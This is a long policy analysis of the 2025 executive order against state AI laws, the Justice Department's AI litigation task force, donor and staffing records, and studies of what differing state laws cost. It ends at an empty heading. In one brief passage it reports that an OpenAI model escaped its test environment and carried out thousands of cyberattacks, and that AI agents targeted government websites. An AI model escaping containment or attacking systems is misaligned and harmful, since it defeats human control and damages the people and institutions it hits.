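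Solon made the same charge against California. According to The Week, he wrote that the state's "woke" regulations require all AI models to be "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", with a $1 million fine for violations. California's SB 53 uses those words to describe a planned public computing cluster. Large developers that break the act's safety rules face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

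Harmeet Dhillon, the assistant US attorney general, relied on this argument when the department joined the Colorado lawsuit in April 2026. The American Conservative called her position "correct on the law and, more importantly, correct on the principle". The magazine also quoted Polis, a Democrat, as saying he generally agreed with the White House's direction on preemption. Polis wanted relief from a law that worried Colorado businesses, but that doesn't necessarily mean he shared Dhillon's view that the law was illegal.

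The bias argument against Colorado's original act would still apply if every state copied the act word for word and there were no patchwork. It also applies to far fewer laws than the patchwork argument does, because requiring a company to publish a safety plan, for example, doesn't change its model's answers.

### Backing the lawsuits, or only a federal law

Some supporters praised the order without endorsing lawsuits against the states. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, applauded it and said he looked forward to working with the White House and Congress on "nationwide standards and a clear rulebook". In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Efforts to Address Patchwork State AI Regulations* (2025), Jordan Crenshaw commended Trump and called it "essential that Congress act", but didn't mention the task force. Businesses had a practical reason to prefer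 a federal statute, since a lawsuit can remove one state's law but can't set a national rule.

Some supporters did defend the order's methods. Sacks promised that the administration would challenge only "excessive and onerous" state AI laws, according to The Center Square's *GOP lawmakers silent on Trump's EO punishing state AI guardrails*. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order "a positive step", partly because it might revive the Commerce Clause as a limit on state technology laws. *Raising the Cost of Bad AI Laws*, a post in the newsletter Out of Control, praised the order for trying to slow state legislation "without overreaching". Its title suggests, as critics alleged, that the order was meant to deter legislators as well as win cases, but the post treated deterring bad laws as a good thing.

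Solon was more doubtful. He called the order a "jerry-rigged solution at best" because the Constitution gives Congress the power over interstate commerce, but he didn't blame Trump for acting while Congress was stuck.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had led the fight against the July moratorium, wrote on 12 December that Trump was "right: we need federal standards to protect kids, creators, consumers, and conservatives". She endorsed only federal standards, which does not necessarily mean she had changed sides or wanted the Justice Department to sue Tennessee.

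| Date | Supporter | On the order or on challenging state laws | On a federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2025 | Perault and Ramaswamy, Andreessen Horowitz | Before the order; saw constitutional limits on state AI laws | Congress should govern the national market |
| 8–12 December 2025 | David Sacks, White House | Backed challenges to "onerous" laws | Wanted one |
| 9 December 2025 | Ted Cruz, senator | Backed the order | Wanted a moratorium on state laws |
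| 10 December 2025 | Steve Scalise, House majority leader | Backed the order | Said Congress might codify parts of it |
| 11 December 2025 | Patrick Hedger, NetChoice | Applauded the order | Wanted national standards |
| 11 December 2025 | Jordan Crenshaw, US Chamber of Commerce | Commended the order; silent on lawsuits | Called it essential |
| 12 December 2025 | Marsha Blackburn, senator | Silent on lawsuits | Wanted standards that protect children and creators |
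| April 2026 | Harmeet Dhillon, Justice Department | Joined the suit against Colorado | Not her subject |

### Governors and populists against the order

Trump said at the signing that the effort had "great Republican support". The party's leaders in Congress did support it, but many Republicans in the states did not. Sludge's *Dem Governors Gathered With AI Lobbyists Ahead of Trump Preemption EO* (2025) recounted that 17 Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders in June 2025 to oppose preemption. It also found that Republican governors were more vocal on the subject than Democratic ones in the months before the signing. The conservative lawyers Baker and Depp favored preemption but acknowledged on 1 December, in *A Federal AI Moratorium Is the America-First Policy the Constitution Requires* (2025), that the issue had "sharply divided" the party.

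Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida was the most defiant. Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025) reports that he had objected to Congress blocking state rules without a "coherent regulatory scheme" of its own, and that he was preparing an AI Bill of Rights for Florida with parental controls and limits on the use of a person's likeness. After the signing, he said the order wouldn't stop him, PYMNTS reported. Governor Spencer Cox of Utah was milder, calling shortly before the signing for a different order that would protect both children and American competitiveness.

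The populists around Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, objected mainly to the technology companies. Bannon told Axios in a text message that Sacks had "face-planted twice" in Congress with "AI Amnesty" and now "completely misleads the President on preemption" (*Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws*, 2025). Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and Trump ally, wrote a Fox News article with a headline urging Congress to stop "Big Tech's AI amnesty scam". These criticisms are close to the Democrats' charge that Trump was rewarding donors, and they are hard to dismiss as purely partisan because Bannon and Davis have no interest in helping Democrats. They offer no new proof, however, that money changed Trump's mind.

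Other conservatives tried to rewrite the order. Axios' *MAGA scrambles to influence Trump's AI executive order* (2025) described two alternative drafts that reached the White House in the week of the signing. One would have made "human flourishing" the main goal of AI policy and set up a working group of federal and state officials. The other would have targeted only state laws that allegedly discriminate by race, sex or similar characteristics. Wes Hodges of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, spoke well of both and called it "extreme" to strike down all state AI laws over "a few bad apples".

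The narrower draft would have dealt with Colorado and left alone the safety disclosures in California and New York. Trump rejected it, which suggests that concern about ideological bias wasn't the only motive for the order.

### The calls to governors and the final text

Before the signing, the White House also asked several Republican governors, whom Axios' sources didn't name, what sort of order Trump could sign. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas had opposed preemption along with DeSantis and Cox, but in the week of the signing her spokesperson said she supported Trump's leadership on AI and wanted to "also protect Americans".

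The signed order differed from the leaked November draft in ways that fit the governors' complaints. It added exemptions for child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI, and it let the Commerce Department commend state laws. Nobody has shown that the calls produced these changes, but DeSantis in particular had campaigned on child safety and data centers.

The exemptions don't bind the task force, so the governors had to rely on Sacks's word that it would leave such laws alone. "Kid safety, we're going to protect," he said at the signing. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House also said it wouldn't target state laws against fraud or laws protecting consumers and children. Since then, however, the administration has sent Utah officials a letter opposing a Republican-led bill on AI transparency and children's safety, and in August 2026 the Justice Department supported xAI's challenge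 to Minnesota's ban on fake nudes.

### Near silence in Congress

The Center Square found that, as of the afternoon of 12 December, no Republican member of Congress who had opposed a moratorium had condemned the order, and only Blackburn had commented on it. Those who had said nothing included Senators Josh Hawley and Ron Johnson and Representatives Chip Roy, Thomas Massie and Marjorie Taylor Greene. Greene had earlier said that states "must retain the right to regulate and make laws on AI".

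One day is a short time to judge these Republicans' silence, but Democrats responded within hours, and several of these Republicans are usually outspoken. When they defied Republican leaders by voting against a moratorium, nearly the whole Senate voted with them. To criticize the order, they would have had to attack Trump by name over something he had just signed. They may also have accepted the child-safety exemption, or expected the courts to deal with the rest.

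Despite his silence, Hawley still supported regulation. When Trump created a voluntary program for testing advanced models in June 2026, Hawley said "I would go farther" and called for mandatory monitoring, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

### How the administration's line moved in 2026

By spring the White House was trying to influence state bills before they became law. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 April that officials had pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to change AI bills that originally resembled the California and New York transparency laws. Both bills shrank to cover only chatbots. Ken Yager, the Tennessee sponsor, told a committee that a White House phone call that morning had led to his amendment. Critics had predicted such softening, but in these cases it came from direct White House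 pressure and not, as far as anyone has shown, from fear of the task force. Axios quoted an unnamed Republican state legislator complaining about "unelected bureaucrats".

The administration was less sure what it wanted at the federal level. In December Trump had said that developers needed "a central source of approval", which sounds like a federal regulator. On 21 May 2026 he postponed an order on government testing of advanced models, hours before he was due to sign it. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said he did so mainly because he "just hates regulation". Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order*, emphasized lobbying by Sacks, whom he called the former AI czar, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The two explanations are compatible, but Axios' account makes it somewhat more plausible that Trump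 would have opposed state AI laws even without any donations.

Trump signed a version less than two weeks later. It lets the government examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but developers can decline, according to WTOP's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented it as part of the same effort as the December order and the March framework for Congress. The administration still wanted a national law at that point, at least officially.

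A series of security incidents increased the pressure for federal action. In July an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and carried out more than 17,000 cyberattacks. When asked about it, Trump said "We're looking at controls" but warned against falling behind China (Mitchell, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*, 2026). By early August, Bannon and Democrats were blaming Trump's ties to the industry for his limited response, Rozen and Alper reported for Reuters.

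In September Todd Blanche, by then US attorney general, took a firmer position against regulation. He told reporters on 15 September that "there's a lot of criminal laws" and that he didn't think it was the Justice Department's role to regulate AI (Reuters, *Attorney General Blanche says DOJ would probe AI-related violations*, 2026). On 24 September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to create a comprehensive framework for AI (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). Three days later Blanche rejected calls for new AI regulation (Bacall, *AG Blanche rejects calls for new AI laws*, 2026). Charles summarized his position in the headline "We Don't Need It".

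This may conflict with the earlier call for one national standard, depending on how broadly Blanche meant it. He was responding to concerns about AI agents that had targeted government websites, and prosecutors can charge the people behind a hack without a new AI law. If he was talking only about crime, he could still favor an act of Congress that preempts the states. But if he meant that the country needs no new AI laws at all, he contradicted the White House, because preemption would require a new law and the March framework also called for federal laws on children's safety, intellectual property and free speech.

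The broader reading would also change the purpose of the task force. Trump had presented the challenges to state laws as a temporary measure until Congress set a national standard. If the administration no longer wants Congress to set one, the lawsuits have no obvious end date, and no national standard would replace the state laws struck down in court.

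## Records of money and staffing

Public records can settle some of the critics' claims about donors and federal lawyers. Campaign groups must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), companies must report their lobbying costs to Congress, and the government publishes its budgets and staff counts. These records don't show motives, since donors don't have to explain their gifts.

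### Gifts to Trump's campaign groups, inauguration and ballroom

The donor charge depends on three claims. The first, that AI companies and investors gave money, is hardly in doubt. The table lists the largest and best-known gifts from before the December order, based on FEC filings, a court settlement and the donor list that the White House released in October 2025.

| Date | Giver | Recipient | Amount |
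|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Elon Musk, owner of xAI | America PAC, his own pro-Trump super PAC | About $240 million |
| 2024 | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, venture capitalists | Right for America, a pro-Trump super PAC | $2.5 million each |
| Around January 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia, and Sam Altman of OpenAI personally | Trump's inaugural committee | $1 million each |
| June 2025 | Elon Musk | MAGA Inc., Trump's main super PAC | $5 million |
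| September 2025 | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | MAGA Inc. | $25 million together |
| September 2025 | YouTube, owned by Google | White House ballroom, to settle a lawsuit by Trump | $22 million |
| By October 2025 | Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Palantir | White House ballroom | Not on the list |

These sums come to about $300 million, and Musk gave roughly four-fifths of it. Robert Weissman's figure of $1.1 billion is larger partly because he included lobbying.

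The inauguration gifts are weaker evidence than they look. The five gifts in the table made up about 2% of the $239 million the committee raised. The biggest donor, the chicken producer Pilgrim's Pride, gave $5 million. Google and Microsoft had also given to Joe Biden's inauguration in 2021. A large company that gives a million dollars seems more likely to be trying to stay on good terms with any new president than to be buying a particular policy.

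Federal lobbying reports must list the bills and subjects a company lobbied on, but not which side it took or how much it spent on each. Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and about $26 million in 2025, but its reports don't show how much of that went toward getting rid of state AI laws.

### What the givers wanted

Most of the companies had openly asked for preemption. OpenAI and Google did so in March 2025, when the White House invited comments on its plans for AI. Andreessen's firm published its constitutional argument against many state AI laws that September. In August 2025, Meta started a super PAC in California to support state candidates who favor lighter regulation of AI. Brockman has said that he and his wife donated to support policies that advance American innovation, a vague reason that fits the same agenda.

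Musk, by far the largest donor, fits the theory worst. In August 2024, while he was funding Trump's campaign, he publicly urged California to pass SB 1047, which was stricter than the law the state eventually adopted. It is therefore hard to argue that he spent $240 million that year to stop states from regulating AI. He also had many other reasons to want Trump elected, including his rocket company's federal contracts. By April 2026 xAI was suing Colorado, so he evidently objected to at least some state AI laws by then.

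### David Sacks's investments

The White House documented part of the conflict of interest that Liana Keesing complained about. Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances unless they get a waiver. The White House gave Sacks two waivers in 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. According to the cryptocurrency waiver, Sacks and his investment firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200 million in related holdings before he started work, including at least $85 million of his own.

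In November 2025, The New York Times counted 708 technology investments that Sacks still held according to his disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The disclosures didn't give the value of the remaining stakes. Sacks dismissed the article as a "nothing burger". His spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules and that government service had cost him money.

A waiver makes an official's work lawful despite a conflict, so Sacks may have followed the rules, as he says, and still have had a conflict, as Keesing says. Almost any software company now has "ties to AI", so how much the conflict mattered depends on the law being challenged. A challenge to Colorado's broad act could have helped many of Craft's start-ups, but a challenge to California's SB 53 could have helped very few.

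Sacks's influence also ended. Reporters were calling him the former AI czar by May 2026, three months before the department backed xAI against Minnesota. The requirement to consult applies to the office of special adviser, so it no longer covered him after he left.

### Whether the gifts caused the task force

House Republicans voted for a ten-year moratorium in May 2025, and Trump called for a single federal standard in a speech that July. The Brockmans gave their $25 million in September, so the gift can't have created Trump's position, although it may have made him keener to act on it when Congress wouldn't. A president who already dislikes regulation has many rules he could attack, and people who have just given him $25 million have a good chance of getting him to prioritize the ones they oppose.

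No email, testimony or other record made public so far ties a gift to the task force. That isn't surprising, because people rarely write such bargains down and often don't make one at all. The records show that the money was given and that most of the givers wanted preemption, but they don't prove that the money led to the task force. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and will be able to subpoena White House correspondence, which would be better evidence than anything in the FEC's files.

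Another test of the charge is whether the industry got its way on other matters. In 2026 it often did, as when Trump put off his order on testing advanced models after technology executives lobbied him. But some federal actions went against AI companies. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the models of Anthropic, which had refused to drop its limits on military uses. This doesn't count against the donor theory, because Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53 and is not in the table above. If anything, it suggests that companies at odds with the administration fared worse.

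The Justice Department's recent actions are a better counterexample, since they apply to donors too. On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors on judging the compliance programs of companies that develop or use AI. Stephen Weiss, an associate deputy attorney general, said that companies should "scope agent authority, monitor impact in real time, and welcome independent testing". A month earlier, J News Network's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) carried a statement in which he promised to "harden regular reporting on SI risk and response". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.) California and New York require similar measures of large developers.

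But the guidance creates no new duty. Prosecutors use such documents to decide how leniently to treat a company that may already have broken the law, so a company that stays out of trouble can ignore this one with little risk. Companies have more reason to worry about a state law with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The department also acted after a summer of serious security incidents, when doing nothing would have been hard even for an administration that owed the industry a great deal. The guidance shows that donors don't get everything they might like, but it is only weak evidence against the claim that they got the task force.

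### A department short of lawyers

The other main criticism was that the task force misuses federal lawyers. Bondi gave it no new positions, so how much its work takes away from other cases depends partly on how many lawyers the department has left.

The Justice Department had 12,955 attorneys at the end of 2024, and about 3,402 left between January 2025 and January 2026, according to Fields's *By the Numbers*, an analysis of federal personnel data by a former FBI analyst. Of those who left, 738 held leadership roles, and 2,069 resigned before they were eligible to retire. New hires offset some of the departures. The law firm Steptoe put the net loss at 21%, or almost 2,700 lawyers, by March 2026.

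Other agencies lost lawyers too, but the Justice Department had the largest drop in raw numbers, according to a New York Times analysis republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Trump administration sees striking exodus of legal talent* (2026). Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, had hired 22 lawyers from across the federal government in the past year, and his office had to defend the first AI law that the department challenged in court.

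The losses were worst in some of the offices most relevant to the task force. The Federal Programs Branch, part of the Civil Division, defends the administration's policies in court and used to bring its preemption suits. Reuters' *Two-thirds of the DOJ unit defending Trump policies in court have quit* (2025) reported that 69 of the branch's roughly 110 lawyers had left or said they would. Fields wrote that the whole Civil Division had lost over 40% of its attorneys, but this is probably a mistake. The court filing that AlterNet quoted gives the same figure for a single "Appellate Section", and it counts temporary transfers as well as departures.

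The Civil Rights Division had lost the vast majority of its 600 employees and had refilled only a dozen or so career positions, the ABA Journal reported. Its chief, Harmeet Dhillon, spoke for the department when it joined xAI's suit against Colorado. The division isn't among the offices Bondi named in the memo, but she left room to add others.

The department's Civil Division has offered bonuses to keep lawyers and attract new ones, and judges have admonished department attorneys for missing deadlines in high-profile cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former DOJ Attorneys Scoff at Civil Division Retention Bonus*. Both suggest that the department is struggling, which it disputes. In January 2026 it described itself as "the most efficient Department of Justice in American history", as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

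On 2 February 2026, less than a month after Bondi created the task force, a senior official told all 93 US attorneys to name one or two prosecutors each for "emergency jump teams". Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Orders Emergency Surge Prosecutors From All US Attorneys* (2026) reported that the teams would go to districts that needed urgent help, usually for a week or two. The order came amid mass resignations of federal prosecutors in Minneapolis. It shows that the department was short enough of staff to be moving prosecutors around the country, but not that the task force took lawyers away from criminal cases, because the jump teams consist of criminal prosecutors and the task force memo drew mostly on civil lawyers and senior officials' staff.

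### A new branch for suing states

While it was losing lawyers, the department was also reorganizing so that it could sue more often. By November 2025 the Civil Division had set up an Enforcement and Affirmative Litigation Branch. "Affirmative" litigation means cases that the government starts or chooses to join, rather than those it has to defend. According to *DOJ’s New Affirmative Litigation Branch* (Schwei, Henthorne and colleagues, 2025), a law firm's briefing for clients, this work had previously been spread across several offices, where many of the lawyers also had heavy defensive caseloads. The new branch has lawyers who work only on affirmative cases.

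Three of their predictions concern AI. They expected more preemption suits against states. They also expected more statements of interest, because the department had never before assigned lawyers to look for private cases worth joining. Finally, they expected the branch to coordinate with private litigants pursuing the administration's priorities. They advised companies to consider whether a federal filing would help them in their existing cases.

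The department's two filings for xAI closely match that description. This partly supports the critics, because the department had built a system that makes it easier for a private company to get federal help in court. It also weakens the idea that xAI got special treatment. The branch predates the task force, and the division's 2025 list of priorities covered diversity programs, antisemitism, transgender medicine, immigration and citizenship, but not AI. The department had already sued Colorado and Minnesota over immigration. A company with no ties to Trump could in principle ask for the same help.

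### How many hours the filings might take

The department hasn't published the task force's hours, so the figures below are illustrative assumptions. They cover one statement of interest and one intervention up to a ruling on whether to temporarily block a state law.

| Task | Intervention (assumed hours) | Statement of interest (assumed hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Research and the decision to take part | 120 | 60 |
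| Drafting the complaint and motion, or the statement | 200 | 80 |
| Briefs on temporarily blocking the law | 300 | 0 |
| Hearing | 100 | 20 |
| Review by supervisors and other offices | 80 | 40 |
| **Total** | **800** | **200** |

The two filings together would take 1,000 hours. Congress funded 1,063 attorney positions in the Civil Division for fiscal year 2026, out of a budget of $414.6 million, according to the Department of Justice's *FY 2027 Budget Request At A Glance*. Not all of those positions are filled. If the division is short by the same 21% as the whole department, it has about 840 lawyers, who would work about 1.5 million hours a year at 1,800 hours each.

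On these assumptions, the two filings would use about 0.07% of the division's annual capacity, or a little over half a year of one lawyer's time. They would cost about $217,000, including support staff and overheads. The estimate could be badly wrong, but even if the intervention went through trial and appeal and took 5,000 hours, it would use only a third of one percent of that capacity. By comparison, sending two prosecutors from every US attorney's office on a single two-week jump team would take nearly 15,000 hours.

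The share is larger if the work falls on a small group of specialists. If the Federal Programs Branch did fall to 41 lawyers and hired nobody, a 5,000-hour case would take up almost 7% of its time. Not every lawyer can do this work, either, and the department keeps losing the kind who can argue a constitutional case in federal court.

Challenging one law in each of the 38 states that had AI laws in January 2026, at 5,000 hours a case, would take about 106 lawyers a full year, or an eighth of the division. The task force has done nothing on that scale. Judging by its known work so far, the complaint that it pulls lawyers away from fraud or antitrust cases is technically true, but the number of lawyers is very small. Counting hours can't test the stronger charge of misuse, which is about whom the lawyers are helping.

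The 2027 budget request contains no sign that the department planned a large campaign. The Department of Justice requested Civil Division money for only one new program, which would add 35 attorneys for litigation over contaminated water at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base. In *The President’s 2027 Budget*, the White House described the division's overall increase of $63 million as money to defend immigration laws and "critical Federal programs" against challenges from "radical left interest groups". The task force could still draw on lawyers hired for those purposes, just as it drew on existing staff in January.

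### Blanche and the Super Intelligence Task Force

Pam Bondi, who created the task force, no longer runs the department. Todd Blanche, who had been Trump's criminal defense lawyer and then Bondi's deputy, was acting US attorney general by 20 May 2026. The Senate narrowly confirmed him on 8 August, with two Republicans voting against him over what they saw as the politicization of the department, according to Richer (2026) in *Blanche seeks to rally a depleted Justice Department workforce*. His arrival brought some continuity, because the deputy's office already had a seat on the task force. The department filed its statement supporting xAI in Minnesota in August as well.

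The department made a larger change on 5 November, when it announced the Super Intelligence Task Force, which is to pursue foreign governments, criminal gangs, and people or companies that use AI unlawfully. The name follows a September order by Trump. Under that order, the department told its staff in October to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most circumstances (Goudsward, 2026, *US Justice Dept tells staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The name doesn't mean that the task force deals only with more advanced AI.

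The Justice Department launched the Super Intelligence Task Force as a separate body with a different job, but it is also taking over the earlier task force's work. *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the news site Nextgov, reports that Blanche ordered this in an internal memo dated 13 October. The new task force will coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and serve as the department's main link to a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

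The AI Litigation Task Force has been folded into a larger organization rather than shut down. Trump's December order still calls for a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and Blanche can't repeal a president's order with a memo. The litigation team will most likely continue as one part of the new body. Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general, leads the Super Intelligence Task Force with Weiss, and Bondi's memo had already made the holder of his office vice chair of the earlier task force.

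State laws are now likely to get less attention. According to J News Network, the November announcement was about hackers, fraud and national security. The December guidance was about companies. The same senior officials now have to divide their time between suing states over AI rules and prosecuting people who misuse AI, with a depleted staff. The department didn't disclose how many people the new body will have or what it will cost, which makes it even harder to tell how many lawyers are still working on state laws.

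## Studies of what differing state laws cost

Supporters of the task force say that differing state AI laws cost companies, especially start-ups, enough to slow innovation. Whether they are right depends on how many state laws bind private companies, how much each law costs to follow, and how much of the work done to comply in one state also counts in another. Researchers have counted the laws fairly well and roughly estimated the cost of complying with a few, but hardly anyone has measured the overlap in compliance work, which heavily affects the total cost.

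### How many laws bind companies

David Sacks's figure of more than 1,200 state bills is about right for 2025. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* puts the total at 1,208, of which 144 became law. But MultiState, which tracks legislation for corporate clients, counts bills on almost anything to do with AI, including study committees, education budgets and driverless cars.

MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) gives a more useful breakdown, covering the 136 laws enacted by 21 November. Only 26 put duties on private companies that build or use AI. Of the rest, 65 dealt with deepfakes, 19 governed only public agencies, and 26 imposed no duties on anyone. The 26 laws that bind companies came from 13 states, and California passed eight of them. Many would never affect a typical start-up. One requires New Mexico's nursing board to write standards for AI in nursing, and another requires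 food delivery apps in California to let customers reach a human.

A one-year tally also leaves out laws enacted earlier, such as Colorado's AI Act of 2024, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act after MultiState finished counting. The number of laws in force was therefore higher than 26, but far below 1,200.

Trackers' totals differ mainly because they define an AI bill differently. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) counted 210 bills after excluding those that mention AI only in passing, update criminal law or fund training. Of those that directly affected companies, governors had signed 11 and were still considering nine. Figures attributed to the same tracker can also differ widely. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) attributes a count of 589 private-sector bills in 2025 to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Future of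 Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (2025) reports that the conference's category for private-sector use holds 10.5% of 1,033 bills, or about 108. New York legislators often introduce the same proposal in both chambers, which MultiState counts as two bills.

Some conservatives objected to the administration's use of these totals. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) argued that the administration's claims didn't reflect the actual state of the law, and cited MultiState's figure of 26.

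In 2026 state legislators introduced more AI bills than in 2025 but had passed slightly fewer laws by midyear. Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, counted more than 1,500 bills in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) found 109 new AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. Fourteen of the 2026 laws regulate companion chatbots and similar products, and at least six restrict how health insurers use AI. California, which usually passes its laws later in the year, had not yet acted. No tracker seems to have sorted the laws from all of 2026 by whether they bind private companies.

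| Tracker | Period | Bills introduced | Laws enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState, broad definition | 2024 | 634 | 99 |
| MultiState, broad definition | 2025 | 1,208 | 144 |
| MultiState, duties on private companies only | To 21 November 2025 | Not given | 26 |
| Gluck and colleagues, bills likely to affect companies | To October 2025 | 210 | About 9% |
| Brennen, AI laws excluding data centers | 2025 | Not given | 159 |
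| Brennen, AI laws excluding data centers | To 1 July 2026 | Not given | 109 |
| Engine, AI-related bills | 2026 sessions | More than 1,500 | Not given |

### The cost of following one state's rules

The most detailed estimate concerns rules that California's privacy regulator adopted in 2025. Covered businesses must audit their cybersecurity, assess privacy risks, and tell people when an automated system will make a significant decision about them. The state commissioned economists, who asked people in the industry how many hours the work would take and multiplied the answers by typical wages. They estimated that a risk assessment would take 120 hours at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per business in the first year (Rinehart, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, 2025). They put software changes for automated decisions at $21,874 to $32,810.

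The California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed the rules in May 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). In its *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, the agency's final estimate is that the rules would cost 52,326 businesses a total of $4.8 billion over ten years. It estimates that a small business would pay $6,058 to $38,225 initially and $16,377 a year afterwards.

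Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, used that annual figure to argue against state AI laws. They said the rules would cost California's small businesses nearly $16,000 a year and make a coffee shop owner hesitate to use AI to expand across state lines. But the regulator expected the rules to cover at most 27,659 small businesses. The average also can't be $16,377, because 52,326 businesses paying that much for ten years would spend $8.6 billion, almost twice the official total. Much of the money isn't for AI, either. In the earlier, higher estimate of $3.5 billion for the first year, cybersecurity audits made up $2.1 billion and automated decisions $0.8 billion, according to a critique for the state's business lobby, CalChamber (2024).

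The official estimate of the cost per business may still be too low. Rinehart, who works at AEI, a free-market think tank, pointed out that small firms often have to hire consultants, who would charge $17,760 for the same risk assessment at $148 an hour. He also asked three chatbots to estimate the hours, and two gave figures of 400 to 580. He called all such estimates "heroic", and the chatbots' guesses aren't evidence of what companies spend.

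Rinehart's ten-year totals are less reliable. He estimated that the risk assessments alone would cost $4 billion to $7 billion, using an official first-year cost of $207 million. Even if that annual cost never fell, the ten-year total would be about $2.1 billion, so his estimate must contain an error or an assumption he didn't state.

### Forecasts of lost jobs

The most widely quoted forecast, 40,000 jobs lost in Colorado in 2030, comes from *Unintended Costs* (2025), by Young, McKennie and Hereford. They wrote it for the Common Sense Institute, a think tank founded by business and community leaders that calls itself "a leading voice for free enterprise". They assumed that Colorado's AI Act would raise production costs by 1% in six industries, including health care and finance, and entered that figure into a commercial model of the state's economy. They didn't measure the Act's costs. The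 Common Sense Institute (2025) called 1% "highly conservative" but gave limited data as one reason for choosing it. If the real increase were 0.1%, the loss would presumably be nearer 4,000 jobs.

The figure of 30,000 jobs, which Thierer cited in 2025 and the Colorado Chamber (2026) was still circulating in June, comes from the same study. The study starts from a finding that the average venture capital deal raised 39.6% less after the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect. Applying that drop to venture capital in Colorado gives 764 fewer jobs in 2030, or 328 fewer in a milder version. The forecast reaches 30,359 only by assuming that the whole technology sector's contribution to growth also shrinks by 40%, which a finding about venture deals doesn't support.

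Crenshaw and Richards then extended the institute's Colorado work to the whole country and estimated losses of 92,000 to 713,000 jobs. The higher number is based on a 1% fall in productivity, which they wrote that the institute "projects." But the institute had taken that 1% from a Florida think tank, the James Madison Institute, which had assumed it when estimating that AI regulation would cost Florida $38 billion.

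The Chamber's calculation models Colorado's requirements applied everywhere, in effect one strict national rule, so it also doesn't measure the cost of differing state laws. If the forecast were right, it would be an equally good argument against a federal law like Colorado's. The App Association (2025), a trade group, says compliance makes up about 17% of the cost of building a regulated AI system, but that figure comes from an EU-funded study and doesn't measure that cost either. S&P Global quotes the group as acknowledging that "the full economic impact remains uncertain".

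### Surveys and the older case of privacy

The Chamber also reported that 65% of small businesses worry about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. One-third said they would scale back their use of AI if faced with rules like Colorado's and California's. Crenshaw and Richards gave no sample size or question wording. The survey covers small businesses in general, not AI start-ups, and people often overestimate how strongly they will react to a new rule. No published survey seems to record what AI start-ups have spent complying with state AI laws.

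Privacy law should offer better evidence, because states have been passing differing privacy laws since 2018. The best-known estimate is from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies. It projected in 2022 that fifty state privacy laws could cost businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year, counting only costs from laws outside their home states. Only three states had comprehensive privacy laws at the time, so this was also a forecast. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) reports that four more states passed privacy laws in 2026 alone, so researchers could now check the forecast against companies' actual spending.

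The European research is stronger because it measured what happened after a law took effect. Besides the fall in venture funding, the Common Sense Institute cites a study that found the GDPR halved the number of new mobile apps entering the market. These findings are a good reason to take the harm to start-ups seriously. But the EU adopted the GDPR partly to replace differing national rules, so the studies show that a demanding law can hurt start-ups even when it is the same everywhere.

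### What the laws might be worth

Most of the cost studies leave out the laws' benefits. The Common Sense Institute said it generally didn't address effects on consumers, so its forecast doesn't count the benefit to someone who gets a loan or job that a biased system would have denied them.

California's regulator estimated benefits of $282 billion over ten years, almost sixty times the cost. The benefit it measured is less cybercrime, worth $1 billion in 2028 and $111 billion in 2037, so the estimate mostly supports the cybersecurity rules, not the AI ones. The regulator's numbers also look inconsistent, since both alternatives it considered, including a less strict one, cost more than the rule it chose. It forecast 92,000 jobs lost in 2028 and 358,000 gained in 2037, so supporters and opponents of the rules can cite the same document.

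There seem to be no published estimates of the benefits of the chatbot laws or of the safety laws for the most powerful models. If a safety law cost developers $10 million a year in total, it would pay for itself by cutting the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point. Nobody knows whether publishing safety plans reduces the risk that much.

### Why fifty laws needn't cost fifty times as much

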